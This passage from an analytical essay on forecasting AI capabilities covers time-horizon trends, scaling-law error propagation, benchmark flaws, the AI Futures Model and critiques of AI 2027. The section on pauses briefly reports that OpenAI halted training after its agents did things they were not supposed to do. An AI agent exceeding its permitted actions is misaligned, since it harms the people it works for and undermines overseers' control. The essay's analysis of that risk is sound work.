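The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few failures to show where its ability ends. The longest tasks in METR's original collection take people about 16 hours, so a time horizon beyond that depends more on the fitted curve than on observed performance. Of the OECD rules, only the stalling and slowing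 ones give a time horizon below 16 hours in 2030.

METR has since tried to raise the limit on the task lengths it can measure. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer. But to show that a task takes weeks, someone has to spend weeks on it. If METR estimates the time instead, its scale depends partly on that judgement.

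Better measurements on such tasks still would not show whether the results carry over to ordinary work. Naam uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that projections based on METR's results, including those that use a capability index as an intermediate step, greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete.

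## Getting from overall capability to a specific milestone

A planner can't tell from an index score or a time horizon for 2030 whether AI systems will be able to find flaws in a bank's software or run a robot in a laboratory. In the downscaling step, a forecaster estimates this by fitting a second curve that relates the overall measure to results on the specific task, then reading off the value at the projected level. Any error in the overall measure carries over into the task estimate, and the second curve can make it much larger.

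### How a small error grows

Most of what researchers know about this step comes from language models whose training they controlled themselves. There the overall measure is usually the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text, and the specific capability is accuracy on a benchmark. The first stage relates loss to training compute, and the second relates accuracy to loss:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

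accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

The first formula is the scaling law again, where E is the lower limit on loss. In the second, L₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls. For multiple-choice tests, researchers add a lower limit on accuracy to allow for guessing.

For an invented benchmark with k = 40 and L₀ = 0.80, a projected loss of 0.80 from the first stage gives a projected accuracy of 50%. If the true loss turns out to be 0.85, accuracy is 12%, and if it is 0.75, accuracy is 88%. With an error of about 6% in the loss, the model could fail most of the questions or answer most of them correctly.

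Errors in projected compute have a similar effect. Suppose E is 0.50 and α is 0.05 in the same example, and compute grows fourfold each year. A model one year behind the projection has a quarter of the projected compute and scores 30% instead of 50%. A model one year ahead scores 69%.

Far from the middle of the curve, a change in loss hardly changes the accuracy. Accuracy is 0.03% at a loss of 1.00 and lower at 1.05. A forecaster whose models are all at the high-loss end can't tell which curve is right, because almost any curve fits scores near zero.

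Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, which the loss usually leaves out. A model that gives the correct option a 40% probability gets the question right if the three other options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that this kind of scoring weakens the link between loss and accuracy, and that specific capabilities of frontier models have remained hard to predict for that reason.

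### Tests on models with known training

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two-stage method, with encouraging results. It used a "ladder" of 16 small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and by less than 2 on half of the benchmarks. The larger of the two models used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, it takes a little under four years to grow that much.

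The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For the smaller target, the first stage put the loss 7% too high, and the predicted accuracy came out 17% too low. Using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the task itself cut the error to 1.4%, but it tripled the error on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, to 4.5%. A forecaster who has to choose the intermediate measure before seeing the result could easily choose the wrong one. Large fluctuations in a small model's loss near the end of training are a warning sign, because the tasks where the loss fluctuated most tended to have the largest prediction errors.

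Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from model and data size in a single step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. A year later, researchers at Apple came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and related accuracy directly to compute:

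−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, which they rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much. They compared it with a more flexible direct curve and two versions of the two-stage method:

| Method | Typical misfit to the training data | Average error of the predictions |
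|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 0.011 | 2.0% |
| Direct, flexible curve | 0.007 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, linear second step | 0.023 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, logistic second step | 0.017 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound from one stage to the next. They add that two-stage curves often fit the training data better but predict worse, as on ARC-Challenge. Their averages don't support the claim of better fit, since the two-stage curves have the largest misfits in the table. The two direct methods better illustrate the danger of judging a curve by its fit, because the flexible curve fitted best but predicted slightly worse than the simple formula.

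The averages in the table match the results for five multiple-choice benchmarks. The simple formula was off by 4.7% over all twelve benchmarks in the study, which include mathematics and programming, and by 13% on one programming test.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues predicted over a much shorter distance, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. A direct fit is probably the better choice under those conditions. They often hold for a developer planning the next model in a series, but they don't hold for someone projecting the best system of 2030.

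### When today's models score zero

Many of the milestones that matter most for 2030 are tasks that current systems fail completely. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a usable trend in such cases by giving the models partial help. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost nothing on their own. The researchers could then fit one curve to compute and help together. Without its upper and lower limits, the formula is

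accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where σ is the logistic curve and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the accuracy of a larger model working alone.

The new method was tested on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way, using GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solve at most about 2% of the problems unaided, while the largest, at 10²³ FLOP, solves 25.9%. Fitted only to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a score 13 points too low. A two-stage fit, which first predicted the loss on the worked solutions and then converted it to accuracy, predicted a score near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The largest model is close to the steepest part of the curve from loss to accuracy, where a small error in the loss makes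 a large difference to accuracy, much as in the invented example.

This was a retrospective test, because the largest model already existed. Chance differences between training runs also had a large effect on the error. Across nine choices of which models to fit, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies at most compute levels and 10.2 points when they used only the original runs. The most accurate version also needs help from a stronger model, which a developer trying to surpass every existing model doesn't have. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 5,000 times 10²³ FLOP.

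### Projecting each question separately

A benchmark score is an average over questions of different difficulty, so two benchmarks with the same score today can develop differently. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, therefore model each question separately:

ability = a × ln(C) + b

P(correct) = σ(d × (ability − difficulty))

This is the equation behind the capability index, with questions in place of benchmarks and d as the slope.

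In an invented example with d = 1, every question on one test has a difficulty of 2, while on a second test half the questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 4. A model with an ability of 2 scores 50% on both tests, but a model with an ability of 4 scores 88% on the first and 74% on the second. A forecaster who knows only the current model's two 50% scores cannot predict this gap.

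Truong and colleagues applied the method to 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Once they had estimated the questions' difficulty, 50 questions per benchmark were enough for reliable scaling estimates. The ability score also carries over to another benchmark, but only if both benchmarks measure the same thing, which is hard to verify for a milestone that has no benchmark yet.

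### Forecasts for AI agents

With frontier systems, forecasters often know little more than release dates and published scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict benchmark scores from such data. Four of them went through an intermediate measure. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. The other was a single score that captures most of the variation across several benchmarks. In tests on 38 past models, the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

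| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Here the second stage usually helped, probably because it let the researchers use more data. They used all models to fit the relationship between capability and benchmark score, and only the few that were the best when released to fit the trend over time. However, some test periods were as short as two months, so the results give little evidence about errors over four years.

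In February 2025 they used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools:

| Test | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

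A model's score depends heavily on its setup, which is the software around it, including its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. As a result, the central forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 with the best setups and January 2028 with a simple one.

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest published scores at the time. That is 6 points below the forecast for the best setups and 27 points above the forecast for a simple setup. The miss is well within the stated uncertainty, since the 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

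The Elo rating is a flawed measure of overall capability because it depends on which answers users prefer. Hobbs and colleagues point out that users didn't prefer GPT-5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4o on a range of tasks, although GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition and GPT-4o scored 42%. Some users disliked GPT-5's more reserved tone, and many probably never ask the kind of question it answers better. A forecast based on user ratings would have missed much of that improvement.

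### Seven kinds of task

Instead of deriving every capability from one overall measure, a forecaster can extend a separate trend for each domain. Hobbs and colleagues did this for software and six other kinds of task. The last column below extends each trend from mid-2025 at a constant rate until it reaches their limit of one calendar month:

| Kind of task | Length at 50% success, mid-2025 | Doubling time | Reaches one month in |
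|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 2026 |
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 2027 |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2030 |
| Computer use by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 2030 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 2031 |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 2032 |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 2040 |

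The domains' order changes over time. Computer use starts far behind driving but, at these rates, reaches the one-month level ten years earlier. A forecaster who ranks the domains by their current levels will therefore get much of the 2030 order wrong.

Some of these dates have little meaning. The science benchmark consists of multiple-choice, exam-style questions, and no such question takes an expert a month. At most, the trend shows that the benchmark will soon be too easy to measure anything. The starting values are also rough. For software, the OECD paper uses 137 minutes in this comparison but 217 minutes for GPT-5 elsewhere. At a seven-month doubling time, that difference amounts to almost five months.

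### Rating abilities by judgement

For some abilities, such as handling a group conversation, there may be no trend to extend. The OECD uses expert ratings for these. Its scales cover nine abilities and run from 1 to 5, with 5 for human-level performance. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scales, and Hobbs and colleagues used them to describe their scenarios:

| Ability | Late 2024 | 2030, progress slows | 2030, progress continues |
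|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If progress stalls, all nine ratings stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores for 2030 hypothetical, and no formula connects them to task lengths or compute. The scores are judgements, and another group of experts could reasonably have chosen different ones.

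Ratings can still include things that a measured trend leaves out. If progress slows, the task length for the simulated robot arm grows from under two minutes to about an hour, yet the rating for physical manipulation stays at 2. Both can be true because AI systems in this scenario can do long tasks in simulation but struggle with the same work in real surroundings. A forecaster who used only the simulated trend would probably be too optimistic about robots in homes.

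Rating capabilities in whole levels also hides a lot of progress. Knowledge, learning and memory stays at level 3 in the slower scenario, although the text describes systems with better recall and far fewer invented facts. A milestone defined as "reaches level 4" could therefore look distant until shortly before it arrives.

### What one overall figure leaves out

A single capability index could be consistent with different doubling times across domains, because performance in each domain could rise with the index at its own rate. But any two systems with the same index score would then have to be equally good at driving, equally good at mathematics and so on.

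AI systems with the same average capability rating can be good at different things, as two variants of the OECD's "continues" scenario show. Systems in "Digital-Only AI" have better memory and social skills than those in "Forgetful AI", but can do less in the physical world. The nine ratings add up to 30 in both variants, so the average is the same. A company that wants to automate a warehouse would find the "Forgetful AI" systems much more useful.

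In real models, training data appears to be one of the main causes of such differences. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models to find what determines the link between loss on general text and loss on specific tasks. Changing the training data shifted that link substantially, while changing the model's size or basic architecture had little effect. Two models with the same general loss can therefore differ on a given task if they learned from different data. In an extreme case, the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone improved on general questions as compute grew but stayed near chance in mathematics and programming.

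Developers choose their data with particular skills in mind, and the mix keeps changing, which is a serious problem for a projection to 2030. Anyone who fits a curve to models from 2023 to 2026 is assuming that the priorities of those years will continue. If developers turn from programming to robotics, the projection will be too high for programming and too low for robotics, even if it is perfect for overall capability.

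A compromise is to let each domain depend on the overall index and to add a separate term for everything the index misses:

log₂(task length) = a + b × index + r

Here a and b are specific to the domain, and r is how much better or worse a particular system is than its index would predict. If past systems have typically been one doubling above or below the curve, the projected task length is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, not counting any error in the index itself. The spread should be wider for a domain that developers have only recently begun to train for.

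### Defining a milestone that lasts

A projection also needs a test that will still work in the target year, and a score on an existing benchmark is often a poor choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

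The audited problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. A system that solved every problem correctly would be sure of scoring only about 84%. The 90% mark in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast and both of the appliedAI Institute's markers are above that level. A system might still reach them, but partly by recalling what the flawed tests require.

For an existing benchmark, it helps to express a score as a share of the range that is really available:

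adjusted score = (score − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing)

If a test has four options per question and the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, guessing gives about 25% and the ceiling is about 90%. A raw score of 70% is then 69% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100% for the same reason.

For a date several years away, it is safer to define the milestone by the work itself and write the test later. Here is an invented example: "Between July and September 2030, at least one AI system on general sale completes half or more of 100 new software tasks, each of which takes an experienced developer about 40 hours. The tasks are unpublished, and independent developers review the results. The system may use any tools, as long as each task costs less than paying an experienced developer to do it."

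New tasks can't have leaked into the training data, and human reviewers can accept a correct solution that an automatic test would reject. Reviewers also make mistakes, so at least two should review each solution. The rule about tools and cost determines in advance whether a result like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% or its 62% would count.

The threshold is set at 50% because scores rise fastest in the middle of a logistic curve, so a small scoring error hardly changes the date on which a system crosses it. On the invented curve with k = 40, a scoring error of 2 points corresponds to an error in the loss of 0.002 at 50% accuracy but about 0.011 at 95%, which makes the date about five times as uncertain at the higher threshold. To forecast when a system will be reliable enough to work alone, it is better to keep the 50% threshold and use harder tasks than to require 95% on easy ones, provided the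 forecaster has evidence linking 50% on the harder tasks to 95% on the easy ones.

The number of tasks limits how precisely a test can measure a success rate. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone often moves the score by 5 points in either direction. More tasks would help, but timing one developer on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours apiece requires 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. Running the AI systems can also be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues put one run of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test at $3,000 to $5,000 per frontier model, so 100 runs would cost $300,000 to $500,000 per model.

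Finally, the definition should state what happens if the test itself has flaws. Reviewers could remove any faulty task and rescore every system on the rest, as long as at least 80 tasks remain. If fewer remain, the forecaster should record the milestone as unresolved. Replacing the test with a benchmark that is popular in 2030 would change the question after some of the answers are known.

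## Inputs that rest on judgement or human decisions

Forecasters can count chips and watts. They have to judge how much AI will speed up AI research, and they can't know whether developers will choose to keep going. Three tests help to sort the inputs of a projection:

- **Unit:** does the input have a unit that doesn't depend on how well AI performs?
- **Timing:** can anyone measure it before the projected result is known?
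- **Limit:** does something known, such as factory capacity, keep it within a range?

| Input | Unit | Timing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operations per second | Orders and building sites are visible well in advance | Factories and power supply |
| Spending | Dollars | Companies announce budgets but can cut them | Cash flow and credit |
| Research speed-up from AI | None; it is itself a measure of AI performance | Surveys and trials exist but disagree | Compute for experiments, to an uncertain degree |
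| Research skill of AI | None | Only early tests exist | None known |
| Willingness to continue | None, though a pause can be counted in months | Developers often decide after seeing results | Work can't fall below zero |

The gain from better algorithms, for which estimates run from about threefold to fiftyfold a year, also fails the unit test.

An input that passes all three tests can still depend on human decisions. Hobbs and colleagues mention a data centre in Chile that Google stopped building after concerns about its water use. Developers may also never order the chips for the next run if disappointing returns put investors off. But a forecaster can see a cancelled order or an empty building site long before 2030 and correct the projection. An error in the assumed research skill of AI systems could go unnoticed for much longer.

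### The OECD's acceleration figure

The OECD's accelerating scenario depends on a number that fails all three tests: the 10% by which each doubling of task length is shorter than the last. With s for this fraction and D for the length of the first doubling in months, n doublings take

D + D(1 − s) + D(1 − s)² + … = D × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

As n grows, (1 − s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds D/s. If D is seven months and s is 10%, that limit is 70 months.

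The starting task length doesn't appear in D/s, so a projection that began in August 2025 with tasks of 26 nanoseconds would also become infinite in June 2031. The assumed acceleration also makes the measured starting length matter less for finite milestones than it would at a constant doubling time. If the true starting length were a thousandth of the measured one, one-month tasks would arrive almost six years later at a constant doubling time, but only 15 months later under the 10% rule.

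The dates that Hobbs and colleagues give for values other than their "relatively arbitrary" 10% range from 2027 to 2037. They don't give the task length behind these dates, but all of them fit about 20 doublings from August 2025:

| Reduction per doubling | One-month tasks (10.7 doublings) | 20 doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | July 2027 |
| 10% | July 2029 | September 2030 | June 2031 |
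| 3% | January 2031 | June 2034 | January 2045 |
| None | November 2031 | April 2037 | Never |

Twenty doublings of 26 minutes come to about 450,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating far earlier, at one month. For one-month tasks, the same range of s moves the date by a little over four years instead of ten. The arbitrary figure has less effect on the projected dates of milestones that are close to what AI systems can already do.

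Past data are consistent with more than one value of s. Task length at 50% success rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings. If the doubling time fell steadily from seven months to four over that period, s was about 7%. But a single change from a slow trend to a fast one would give the same start and end points, and the expansion of reinforcement learning could have caused such a change. In that case, s would be zero from now on.

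There is also an argument from first principles that the doublings must eventually speed up. AI systems may eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, and a time horizon that compares them with people would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. However, METR scores a system on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person would. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so even an AI system that beats every human could have a finite time horizon. And even if the doublings must eventually speed up, it doesn't follow that they will do so before 2030.

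### How the AI Futures Model works

The OECD's rule does not include a cause for the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to calculate one. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model of when AI could take over programming. It replaced that model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation runs in a loop:

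1. The forecaster projects the leading company's compute and staff. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Training compute times the algorithmic gain A gives effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, and the model combines AI and human coders into one amount of coding labour. Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so quadrupling their number only about doubles the pace.
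4. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through. A shortage of one can be only partly offset with more of the other.
5. The number of experiments is multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The result is research effort, R.
6. Research effort improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

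The last step has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R

A positive β again means that ideas get harder to find. But R now includes the work of AI systems, so progress can lead to further progress.

The loop doesn't say how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the December version, the forecasters extended METR's trend in task length as a function of effective compute and chose a length at which programming would count as automated. That choice is one of several that rest mainly on judgement:

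| Parameter | Value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 3 years, later 1 year (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next | Doublings get easier | Argument from first principles |
| Current doubling time of task length | 5.5 months, later 4 to 4.5 | METR's data, interpreted by the forecasters |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's | 3.7 times, later 4 (Eli Lifland) | Judgement and a small survey |
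| Rate at which AI's research taste improves with effective compute | 2.1, later 2.3 (Lifland) | Progress in other skills, then an early test |

The values for research taste matter most after AI has taken over programming. In the model, skill grows exponentially with each standard deviation above the median. A researcher about three standard deviations above the median is worth 3.7 median researchers, so one nine standard deviations above would be worth roughly 50. No such person has ever existed, so nobody can check the figure. The model reduces such values with a cap on taste, but the forecasters had to choose that cap too.

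### When AI research would run away

The loop can settle into steady progress or speed up without end, and the threshold between the two follows from the equation. Suppose that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and only research taste improves. If every doubling of A brings m doublings of taste, research effort is proportional to A^m, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, AI's skill grows faster than ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of research speed then takes

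r = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. This r has the same role as 1 − s in the OECD's rule, so any value below 1 leads to infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so r was about 1.2 and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. If m were 27% higher, r would be 1. That margin is small for a quantity that nobody has measured directly. In 38% of the model's simulations, the doublings got faster. In the AI 2027 version, r was about 0.7, so its central case included doublings that got faster.

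Progress in the full model can speed up for a while even with r above 1, because compute keeps growing and AI coders keep improving. The evidence from current systems is inconclusive. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated that capability gains were not yet raising research productivity enough for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs.

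### How the dates moved

In December 2025, the new model moved the central date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. This comparison uses Lifland's median parameters and assumes in both versions that doublings get easier. About two of the five added years came from a smaller projected effect of AI on research before coding is automated. The old model left out diminishing returns, so an AI system that doubled research output would permanently double the rate of algorithmic progress. A bug in it also made the speed-up before full automation too large. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, accounting for experiment compute added another, and revised parameters added the last.

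Most of the change came from rewriting the model, not from new evidence about AI.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because he was impressed by Opus 4.6.

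That second change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of Kokotajlo's total shift. The effect is probably smaller in the full model, where doublings get faster over time. The new doubling time was based on data that anyone can examine, but another forecaster could have looked at Opus 4.6 and left the requirement at three years.

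The shape of the curve matters more than either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can move the projected date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work could give a narrower range of dates.

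The AI Futures Project has since moved in that direction. Its later 2026 update gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If this doubles every D months, the time from the current uplift U₀ to the required uplift U* is

t = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

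Kokotajlo's median values are a current uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Keeping the last two fixed, the estimates of current uplift that he considered lead to these waiting times:

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate for AI research labour as a whole | 24 |
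| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

METR believed its own study was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff have probably overestimated their gains. Yet the highest and lowest estimates lead to dates only about two and a half years apart, while different shapes for the time-horizon curve lead to dates 21 years apart. This supports METR's case for uplift. However, the simple formula assumes that uplift will keep growing exponentially, and the doubling time is uncertain.

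The third approach links a leading AI company's revenue to its capability and extrapolates to the revenue it might have when coding is fully automated. All three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift values. Three methods with separately chosen parameters would be a better check.

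### titotal's critique of AI 2027

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published the most detailed public criticism of the original AI 2027 model. Much of it concerned the choice of curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure the OECD later used too. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting point. The model fixed the reduction at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

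A reader tested this by lowering the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because not every simulation used the accelerating curve.

titotal also showed how little the data could say about the curve. METR had published only 11 data points at the time. Two accelerating curves with three fitted parameters each matched them almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. The AI 2027 model had at least nine parameters. titotal preferred METR's plain exponential because so few points can't support anything more complicated.

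Other criticisms concerned the way the model used evidence:

- The model was meant to assume that AI had sped up research by 3 to 30% since 2022. When titotal ran the equation backwards, it implied a speed-up of about two thirds.
- The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set themselves. They replied that the fit had informed their choice.
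- A graph that the group had circulated as a rough picture of its forecast didn't come from the model.

The forecasters disagreed with most of the critique but accepted several corrections. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon version's median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The group argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. It compared AI 2027 to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting how it will go.

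titotal seems right about the curve. A shift of more than two years from fixing known problems also means that the original date deserved much less confidence than its detailed simulations suggested. But this doesn't make the plain exponential free of judgement. It sets s to zero and assumes that whatever AI contributes to research is already in the trend or will be offset by something else. That may be a better guess than 10%, and it is certainly easier to understand, but it is still a guess about the same unknown.

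The reply is also right that a written model helps, at least in that titotal could find the 10%, test it and show its effect, which nobody could have done with an intuition. But a war game needs only a plausible course of events, while the AI 2027 model attached probabilities to dates. A scenario can be useful for preparation even if those probabilities are badly wrong.

### Pauses as inputs

None of these equations accounts for a developer deciding to pause training, as some did in 2026, and forecasts of chips or electricity would not have predicted when those pauses happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further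 incidents with its agents, and would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards.

If a pause stops all progress for P months and task length otherwise doubles every D months, the projected level for the target year falls by a factor of 2^(P/D). For the constant-rate projection of 150 hours in July 2030, with D at seven months, this gives:

| Length of pause | Task length in July 2030 |
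|---|---|
| None | 150 hours |
| Two weeks | 143 hours |
| Six months | 83 hours |
| One year | 46 hours |

Under the OECD's accelerating rule, a one-year pause would cut the projected length 128-fold, from 84,000 hours to about 650, because the pause removes the year with the fastest doublings. Milestone dates are much less sensitive, since under either rule every milestone after the pause arrives one year later.

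In practice, a pause usually delays progress by less than its own length, because chips continue to arrive and researchers can run smaller experiments or plan the next training run. Projections also usually concern the best AI system in the world, so a pause at one company matters only until a competitor catches up. If the leader stops for six months and the next developer is two months behind, the frontier is delayed by about two months. A pause by all leading developers would have a much larger effect, so a forecaster needs to specify who pauses and for how long.

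Pauses also depend on capability. OpenAI's pause came after its agents did things they were not supposed to do, and more capable agents can do more damage. If incidents become more serious as AI improves, long pauses are most likely in the scenarios with the fastest progress. A projection that leaves this out will overstate the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

One way to include such decisions is to treat them as branches. If q is the probability of a long pause before the target year,

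P(L > x) = (1 − q) × P(L > x | no pause) + q × P(L > x | pause)

Suppose the chance of exceeding 100 hours in July 2030 is 60% without a pause and 25% with one. If the probability of a pause, q, is 20%, the overall chance falls to 53%. These figures are invented, and q will always be a judgement, but anyone who disagrees with it can use another value.

The other way is to leave the decision out of the forecast and say so. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had explicitly excluded them. The group has also begun to simulate the leading company's training runs, which lets it estimate the effect of a policy that cuts compute. Dates that assume no such slowdown are useful for judging such a policy, but predicting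 what will actually happen in 2030 also requires the probability of a slowdown.

### Do non-physical inputs make a projection unreliable?

Like AI scenarios, climate scenarios start from assumptions about things nobody can yet measure, such as population, politics and economic growth in 2080. But researchers then convert these assumptions into tonnes of emissions, and from there the calculation relies heavily on physical laws, which no government can change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whether it comes from an economic boom or a war. Scientists still disagree about how strongly the planet will respond to emissions, but they can test their models against past temperatures.

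AI projections don't have this separation. They convert social assumptions into chips and operations, much as climate projections convert storylines into emissions. But the next step, from effective compute to capability, relies on a fit to past systems, and developers can change that relation by choosing different training data. Capability also feeds back into the calculation when AI systems do research. Warming can also affect emissions, by damaging economies or changing policy, but in the AI Futures Model the feedback from capability to research becomes a main driver of progress within a few years.

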